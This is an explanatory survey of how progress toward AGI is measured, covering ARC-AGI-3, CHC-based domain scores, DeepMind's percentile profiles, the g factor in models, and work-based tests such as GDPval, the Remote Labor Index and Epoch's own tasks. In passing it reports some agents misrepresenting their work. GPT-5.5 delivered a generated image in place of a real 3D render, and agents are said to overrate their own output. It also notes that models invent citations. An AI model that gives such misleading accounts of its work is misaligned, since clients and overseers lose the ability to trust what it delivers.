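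The disagreement about how to build AI is about more than words. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a set of specialized systems to beat one system that tries to do everything. But they make an exception for a single system that develops specialized parts, which makes their prediction hard to test. If one model were the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry, they could say that it contained two specialists.

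LeCun and Chollet both put learning first. LeCun has quoted a line attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know" (The Decoder, 2026). Chollet has spent years trying to test how well AI systems handle problems they don't already know how to solve.

### Testing the ability to learn

Chollet published the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Every puzzle is different, so memorizing answers shouldn't help. The test remained difficult for AI until 2024, and a harder version followed in 2025.

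Training data eventually became a problem even for the ARC tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it says it believes that leading models were trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. Its evidence includes a case where Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colors using the ARC puzzles' code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

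The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

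To keep prior knowledge from helping too much, the games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on things people seem to understand from infancy, for example that objects don't vanish and that some things move with a purpose. The designers also checked that players were unlikely to win by luck. As a general rule, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though the introductory levels can be easier.

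The foundation defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can," so the score depends on efficiency. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that took 20 actions would get 25%. Without the squaring it would get 50%, which the designers thought was too generous. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts as zero.

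Only moves in the game count as actions. An AI can think for any length of time between moves, or consider thousands of possibilities, without losing points. The score therefore reflects how much experience a system needs within the game, which is one part of Chollet's formula. It doesn't account for computing time, money, or what the system learned before the game began.

### Which people set the standard

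Nearly 500 members of the public tried the games at a test center in San Francisco. At first, the "person" in the formula was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026, announced a change to the median player because the second-best score depended too much on luck. On at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution.

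ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level wouldn't lower a very good player's overall score too much. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

An AI that meets the new standard, finishing every game as efficiently as the median successful player, does much better than a typical adult would. The median includes only people who finished the level, and many didn't. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Only 2 of 14 people finished one of the public games, and only 2 of 12 finished another. Across all 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

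### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When the test came out, the best AI score on the main leaderboard was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 got 0.1%.

Part of the difficulty was memory. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, since the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The official harness, the software that passes the model information and carries out its moves, kept only what the model wrote in its reply each turn and discarded its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when researchers let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarize long conversations. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got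 past the first on the official leaderboard.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also uses the company's own features for keeping earlier reasoning and shortening long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 results on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much reasoning the model does.

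| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost perfectly at every setting, and its best result cost less than the best one with the Standard harness. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a weakness of AI even after models could finish the games.

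Astra had reached human level in actions, but not "at human cost." The 99.9% result cost about $340 a game, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

Whether Astra's real score is 62.7% or 99.9% depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But people don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions in which people played.

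The foundation has good reason to be wary of harnesses. In early tests, a harness that Duke University researchers had developed for a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter, however, uses general features that weren't designed for these games. The 99.9% is probably the better guide to how well Astra learns such games, because the 62.7% also depends on how well it takes notes.

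*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%, again with the Provider Adapter. Small systems have improved too. In the foundation's annual competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The model learned each test game, without having trained on any of them, by trying a few moves at a time and keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices, so the score partly reflects the work of preparing the system for this kind of test. ARC Prize keeps such systems off its main leaderboard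 for the same reason.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone, but it said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games are small and predictable. Each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, but much of what people learn to do has neither.

The games are also short. The designers wanted people to be able to finish each one within about 20 minutes, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Learning to be a nurse or run a business takes years, and involves remembering what happened last month and noticing when old habits no longer work. A system could be excellent at learning over minutes but poor at it over months, and ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't reveal that weakness.

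The score also doesn't show how much Astra's training had prepared it. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, so memorized solutions probably don't explain the score. But Chollet's formula also includes what a system knew at the start, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure that for Astra. People also benefit from prior knowledge to some degree, since an adult starting a new game has decades of experience with other things.

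The definition ARC Prize uses requires a system to be able to learn *any* skill a person can. Astra has shown that it can learn one kind of skill very efficiently. To test the rest, someone would have to choose a wide sample of human skills, so even a definition based on learning needs a list of tasks. ARC Prize is now considering how its next tests could cover open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems.

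## Scoring a system against the range of human mental abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century building a list of human mental abilities. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors have used this list to create a percentage score for how close a system is to AGI. A team at Google DeepMind has instead proposed comparing AI with a large sample of adults, one ability at a time.

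### The theory behind the score

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single underlying ability, called *g* for "general intelligence," explained the pattern. Later researchers found the same pattern in many other tests and populations, but they still disagree about its cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes two views. *g* may be a real capacity, such as mental speed, or it may be only a statistical summary that appears because different tests draw on many of the same smaller abilities.

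The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It arranges mental abilities in three layers, with *g* at the top. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what a person has already learned). The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spotting a pattern or scanning a map.

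Researchers found these groups with factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying tests whose scores rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to know a lot of facts, so vocabulary and general knowledge probably belong to the same broad ability. Almost all major IQ tests now follow CHC to some extent.

### Ten domains and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of mental abilities to define what it would mean for AI to match a well-educated adult. One co-author, Kevin McGrew, combined Carroll's theory with Cattell and Horn's, and his version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest.

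Each domain counts for 10% of the total, and a total of 100% means AGI. The table gives the paper's results in each domain as a percentage of full marks.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 40% | 100% |
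| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize a story the user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that folds into a cube | 0% | 40% |
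| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 could process images and sound, which GPT-4 could not, and it was much better at mathematics and reasoning. But neither model could keep what it learned from one session to the next, and both lost points on memory retrieval because they often made things up.

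Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't provide a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date when models master a particular test, but it also lets two graders reach different totals.

A score of 57% is well short of AGI under this definition, but it isn't clear how far it is from what a real well-educated adult would score. Full marks require mastery in all ten domains, which is more than a college degree implies. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticize existing measures, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

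No full set of scores for a 2026 model seems to be public. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports results for later models, but on text and vision benchmarks rather than the ten domains. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which is useful for comparing models with each other but isn't a percentage of human ability. GPT-4 scored 126 on this index, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.

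The best models would probably improve on at least one of GPT-5's zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a part of the reasoning domain that involves working out an unstated rule from feedback. The ARC-AGI-3 games require much the same skill, and GPT-6 Astra played them almost perfectly with one harness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites that result in its review of whether Astra is AGI.

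### What one zero does to the total

An average is a compensatory score, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. GPT-5's ten scores show how much depends on this choice:

- **Average:** (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) ÷ 10 = 57%.
- **Geometric mean:** Multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so the result is 0%.
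- **Minimum:** The lowest score is 0%.

GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI by the average, but had made no progress by the other two measures. The next table shows the effect of changing only the score for long-term memory storage.

| Memory storage | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 1% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

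The average hardly changes even if the model gains a useful amount of memory. The geometric mean is too sensitive, jumping from 0% to 39% when the model gains only a tiny amount.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score could mislead. A system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, a condition they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

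Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. His formula has a setting, *p*, and low scores reduce the total more as *p* falls. The formula gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1, the geometric mean at 0, and the harmonic mean at −1. He averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He started from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.

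The 24% depends heavily on the range of *p* values used. GPT-5 scores 58% at *p* = 1 (the ordinary average), 50% at 0.5 and 16% at 0, but about 0% at −0.5 and −1. Negative values add almost nothing, so extending the range further below zero would lower the overall score, and narrowing it around the ordinary average would raise it. If the memory score rose from 0% to 30%, the same formula would give about 54%, although the ordinary average would rise by only three points.

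Even the 16% is partly artificial. The true geometric mean is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%.

Fourati thinks 24% is still too generous because each domain score is itself an average. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning despite its zero for adaptation, and a weighted geometric mean would cut that score to 19%. He also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the lower figure, because there is no reason why the share of puzzles a model solves should equal its share of human abilities.

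The stricter measures also treat every domain as essential. A deaf adult who scored 0% on auditory processing and 100% on every other domain would have an average of 90%, but a geometric mean and a minimum of 0%, which would be an absurd measure of that person's general intelligence.

The result also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. McGrew's list has a single ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which *A Definition of AGI* splits into two domains. GPT-5 scores 0% on one and 40% on the other. If they were one domain, it would score 20%, the average of the two, and its average over the nine domains would be 61%. Its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54% and its minimum from 0% to 20%, with no change in the model.

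Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, raises a more basic problem with adding the scores. A gain of five points in mathematics may not represent the same amount of improvement as five points in memory, and giving the domains equal weight doesn't make them comparable. Whether a strength can make up for a weakness also depends on what the system is for. In legal research, skill at mathematics doesn't make up for inventing a citation. A lack of long-term memory hardly matters to someone who wants a single letter translated, but matters a lot to an employer who wants an assistant to learn a job over several months.

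### Google DeepMind's profile of percentiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a way to measure progress without reducing it to one number. Drawing on psychology, neuroscience and other cognitive science, they list ten "faculties", which differ from the ten domains above. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

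Their protocol has three steps:

1. **Test the system.** Evaluators give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, and the tasks should vary in difficulty and format. Evaluators should keep them private so that models can't train on them, and an independent group should check the tasks and the results.
2. **Test people.** A large, representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school does the same tasks under the same conditions.
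3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is.

If a system were better than 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning, Burnell and colleagues would conclude that it has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want more evidence before drawing conclusions, because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

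If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. A system above the median in all ten would therefore be more consistently capable than a typical adult.

The two approaches also treat workarounds differently. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying ability. They use the term "capability contortions" for using one strength to hide a weakness, such as keeping a huge amount of text in working memory because the system can't store anything permanently. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system can do, however it does it, and would test it with its built-in tools. An assistant that saves a grocery list in a file and reads it back the next day has done the task, but Hendrycks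 and colleagues don't accept database lookups as a substitute for a memory that learns from experience.

The paper offers a plan for measuring AI but no results yet, and its three example profiles are of hypothetical systems. Few good tests existed for metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties were public, so models may have trained on them. The team said it was working with academics to build private tests.

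Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. They would also look separately at a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks. They don't make creativity a faculty of its own because it is hard to judge objectively, although their framework includes some abilities that contribute to it. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier studies of one part of creativity, coming up with many different ideas, generally found leading models at or above the human average but below the most creative people.

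Burnell and colleagues also don't yet know how well the faculties predict performance in real work. They expect, for example, that a system that can't plan would struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate such links.

### Whether human tests work on machines

An IQ test takes an hour or two, yet it predicts a good deal about how someone will do at school and work, because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. A model's score may predict much less because, as Chollet points out, it can result from training on similar puzzles. The main objection to both frameworks is therefore that the same test may measure different things in people and machines.

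*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives an example of a test making models look worse than they are. Raven's Progressive Matrices tests reasoning by asking people to choose the picture that completes a pattern. Top models did worse than most people when given the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given written descriptions of the same problems. The logic hadn't changed, so the picture version was probably testing the models' vision more than their reasoning. Models also did much worse on ARC puzzles when an engineer made the grids larger, a change people would hardly notice.

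A single weakness can also lower the total by reducing scores in several domains. GPT-5's poor vision lowered its scores in visual processing, reasoning, working memory and speed, because all four domains include visual tasks.

Reynolds accepts that CHC helps ensure a test covers different kinds of ability. But that doesn't show that machine abilities fall into the same groups as human ones, or that a score predicts how a machine will behave elsewhere. He cites a study by Jung and colleagues that ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires designed for people. The rankings didn't match how the models behaved in related tasks, and for sexism and racism they were reversed. The study shows why researchers need to recheck human tests before using them on machines, but it doesn't refute the AGI score, because the questionnaires measured attitudes rather than mental abilities.

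### Whether AI has a *g* of its own

Researchers can check whether machine abilities are correlated by giving many models the same set of tests, as they would with people. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 tests, and found a strong general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. But according to Reynolds, the four narrower factors they found beneath it had no clear interpretation, so the study didn't reproduce the structure of human abilities described by Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Ilić and Gignac thought the general factor reflected achievement, or learned knowledge, more than intelligence.

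Krakauer looked at whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. He used principal component analysis, which finds the single combined score that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If models that did better on one benchmark always did better on the others by a proportional amount, that score would capture 100% of the variation.

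For the 19 models with scores on all five of Krakauer's main benchmarks, it captured 90%. The equivalent figure for people is usually 40% to 60%. The figure for models is higher partly because newer models are better at almost everything, but it was still 77% after Krakauer removed the effect of release dates. Models may also resemble each other because companies train them on much of the same text and try to do well on the same benchmarks.

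He then looked at separate periods, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Variation captured by one score |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the "rise and fall" of the general factor. He thinks the factor was strongest when every company was building larger versions of the same kind of model, and that it weakened when companies began to specialize, for example by training models to reason at length or use tools.

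There is good evidence for a general factor in these benchmarks, but not that it has weakened. The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. He puts more weight on a drop from 92% to 77% between the two periods when a test of PhD-level science is included, but that compares just seven models in each period. Many recent models also scored close to full marks on some of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation for any factor to explain.

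Krakauer also reports signs of a trade-off. After he removes the general factor, models that do relatively well on PhD-level science tend to do relatively badly on school arithmetic, with a correlation of −0.80. But removing the general factor makes some negative correlations unavoidable, because a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on another. With five benchmarks that contribute about equally, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and his average is −0.24. His results may show which skills go together, but they don't show that improving one makes another worse.

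A strong general factor doesn't show that any particular model is general, either. Suppose every model scored twice as high on mathematics as on memory. The two scores would be perfectly correlated, yet every model would have the same lopsided profile. Krakauer's benchmarks also don't test hearing or whether a model remembers last week's conversation, so his results can't show whether those abilities correlate with the others.

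### The case for the ten-domain score

Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott argue that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive need a common definition they can test, though they don't claim that this one captures what everyone means by AGI. They also argue that the profile shows which abilities are still missing. They expected ordinary research and engineering to fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. But they thought long-term memory would need a breakthrough, perhaps about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

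The framework also has some protection against misleading tests. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to reword questions or use new ones, in case a model has trained on the originals, and they usually don't treat a high score on one dataset as proof that a system can do the task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that psychologists had settled on the broad abilities before the dispute about AGI began. A company therefore can't simply choose the abilities its model is good at, although Hendrycks and colleagues did choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

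These points make a good case for using CHC as a checklist. An evaluator who tests all ten domains directly doesn't have to assume that a model good at mathematics also has a good memory, so the checklist works even if machine abilities aren't correlated the way human abilities are.

The claim that a score of 100% would mean AGI is harder to defend. As Reynolds points out, a system could pass tests in many subjects because it is generally capable, or because the tests all use familiar formats and short, self-contained questions. Adding the same kind of test in more subjects can't show which explanation is right. Evaluators would have to change the test conditions, for example by giving the system longer tasks, live information and people to deal with.

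## Scoring a system against paid human work

Unlike short exam questions, paid work can test whether a system can complete a job that lasts for months, handle vague instructions, and produce a result that someone finds good enough to pay for. Two well-known definitions of human-level AI therefore compare machines with workers.

### Nilsson's test and OpenAI's charter

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his requirement that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans." Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. If machines could do 50 of an economy's 500 kinds of jobs, AI would be 10% of the way to passing the test.

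MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) treats this test as harder than two other practical tests: walking into an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee, and enrolling at a university, taking classes like any other student and earning a degree. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a machine would need a capable body to pass.

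OpenAI gave its own definition of AGI in its 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This requires better performance than Nilsson's test does, but across a narrower range of jobs. A machine that did every job about as well as a mediocre employee would pass Nilsson's test but fail OpenAI's. A machine that beat everyone at 60% of all work and was hopeless at the rest would be AGI under the charter, but would only partly meet Nilsson's standard.

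### What "most," "outperform" and "autonomous" leave open

Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners and builders who earn $30,000 a year and 40 office workers who earn $90,000. An AI outperforms people at all the office work and can do nothing else. Office work makes up 40% of the jobs but 67% of the pay, so the AI is AGI only if "most" means most of the pay rather than most of the jobs.

Now suppose the AI can do 80% of the tasks in every job but not the remaining 20%. It can do most of the work by either count, but it scores zero on Nilsson's test because it can't do any single job from start to finish.

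"Outperform" in OpenAI's test could refer to quality or to value for money. In the hairdresser example from AI Impacts, machines replace every hairdresser by giving haircuts that are slightly worse but far cheaper. The machines pass the test if "outperform" refers to value for money, but fail if it refers to quality, even though no hairdressers are left. They would not meet the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to be both better and cheaper.

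Nilsson's word "acceptably" fits this case best, because customers do accept the haircuts. But what people accept depends on the price. Someone who would complain about a clumsy $40 haircut might be happy with the same haircut for $2, so a machine could pass just by getting cheaper.

"Highly autonomous" is just as vague. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes an experiment in which he told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 cities and counties.

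Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed in the plan, but he stopped the experiment before the business opened. He suspected the business could work with a few hours of human help a week. Three hours a week is about 40 times what he had offered, but still far less than most owners put into a small business. The charter gives no way to decide whether a system that needs that much help is "highly autonomous."

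### Comparing finished work

In 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, its own measure of how well AI does paid work. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the US economy, and each requires producing something a client or manager might ask for, such as a report or a presentation. Experts in the relevant field compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which.

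Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after the benchmark's release, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better. Yet AI's economic effects remained small, so matching experts on GDPval evidently didn't mean a model could replace them.

The way GDPval counts wins may be part of the reason. According to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, human graders agreed on which version was better 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud, caused 2.7% of the AI's losses. A model that lost 500 out of 1,000 tasks would therefore make about 14 such errors. GDPval counts each one as a single loss, the same as a slightly duller presentation, although an employer would consider it worse.

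The podcast also discusses an objection to judging AI by the documents it produces at all. Much office work is coordinating with other people, and the report or presentation is only a small part of it. For example, writing a better budget than the finance manager doesn't show that an AI can get three departments to agree to one.

Others object to how the jobs were chosen. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their test has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the leading models, but it can't show whether AI outperforms people at *most* valuable work, because that question covers the whole economy.

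A system's score also depends heavily on the quality an employer requires. MIT researchers rated AI's work on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits and 9 meant superior. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) reports that models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks in late 2025, but that their chance of a 9 never exceeded 50%, however much time they had.

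### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete projects that professionals have already done for pay. An agent is a model that can use software and take many steps by itself. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

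When the index came out in 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions weren't of professional quality, and 35.7% were incomplete or damaged, with videos that stopped early or empty folders. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates for three models from 2026: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5.

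Some of this increase may come from better test conditions. Agents could now spend up to 24 hours on a project and use more than 30 professional programs, with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate AI critic also inspected each piece of work and sent it back for revision, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval but automated only 2.5% of the freelance projects, so the choice of test matters a great deal. Both tests compare AI with paid experts, but a freelance project often requires specialized software and several files that have to fit together. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was a crude, untextured shape.

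An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, so the Center for AI Safety still uses people. It tried an AI judge, which ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%. Like the agents it was judging, the AI judge was weak at using professional software.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's task lengths, which Ord used to calculate what AI work costs, come mostly from software tasks. METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% length is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the stricter 80% length is the one at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

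Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% length is two hours, but its 80% length is 30 minutes. METR's first estimates for GPT-5, in 2025, were a little over two hours at 50% and under half an hour at 80%.

Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who can see at once that the code doesn't work may be happy with 50%, since trying again is easy. But even 80% is low for a job with many steps. If a job requires five independent steps to succeed, each with an 80% chance, the chance of finishing is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

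Length also seems to be a poor guide to difficulty outside software. When the Center for AI Safety sorted its freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. So a model with a 50% length of two hours can do half of the two-hour tasks in programming and similar work, but not necessarily half of all two-hour jobs.

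### Six models try to do Epoch AI's work

Epoch AI tests models on the work of its own staff. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an October round of 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

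The work is judged against Epoch's requirements for an employee, and the score is the share it meets. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, so whether they were human-level at that task depended on whether Epoch would otherwise have used a contractor or an employee. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to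 better work by people.

An average of 82% doesn't mean that AI is 82% of the way to doing the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an article about the October round, points out that a model may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, a research plan could meet 16 out of 20 requirements and still be useless if one of the four it misses is that the experiment can answer the question. Someone also has to find and fix each mistake, which reduces the time saved.

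The finding that no model passed any task may also understate what AI can do, because Epoch has removed at least one task that AI could usually do. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the October round and now partly automates it. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do, models will keep failing the remaining tasks however much they improve. The results also come from a single research organization, so while they are good evidence that the best models of late 2026 couldn't replace its employees, they don't show what share of all jobs AI can do.

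### Why open-ended work is harder

In the October round, the leading models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. The most likely explanation is that clearly defined work gives automatic feedback, while a dull research plan or a confusing chart triggers no error. When a program crashes, a model can detect the problem and try again. Developers can also train models on huge numbers of problems that a computer can mark.

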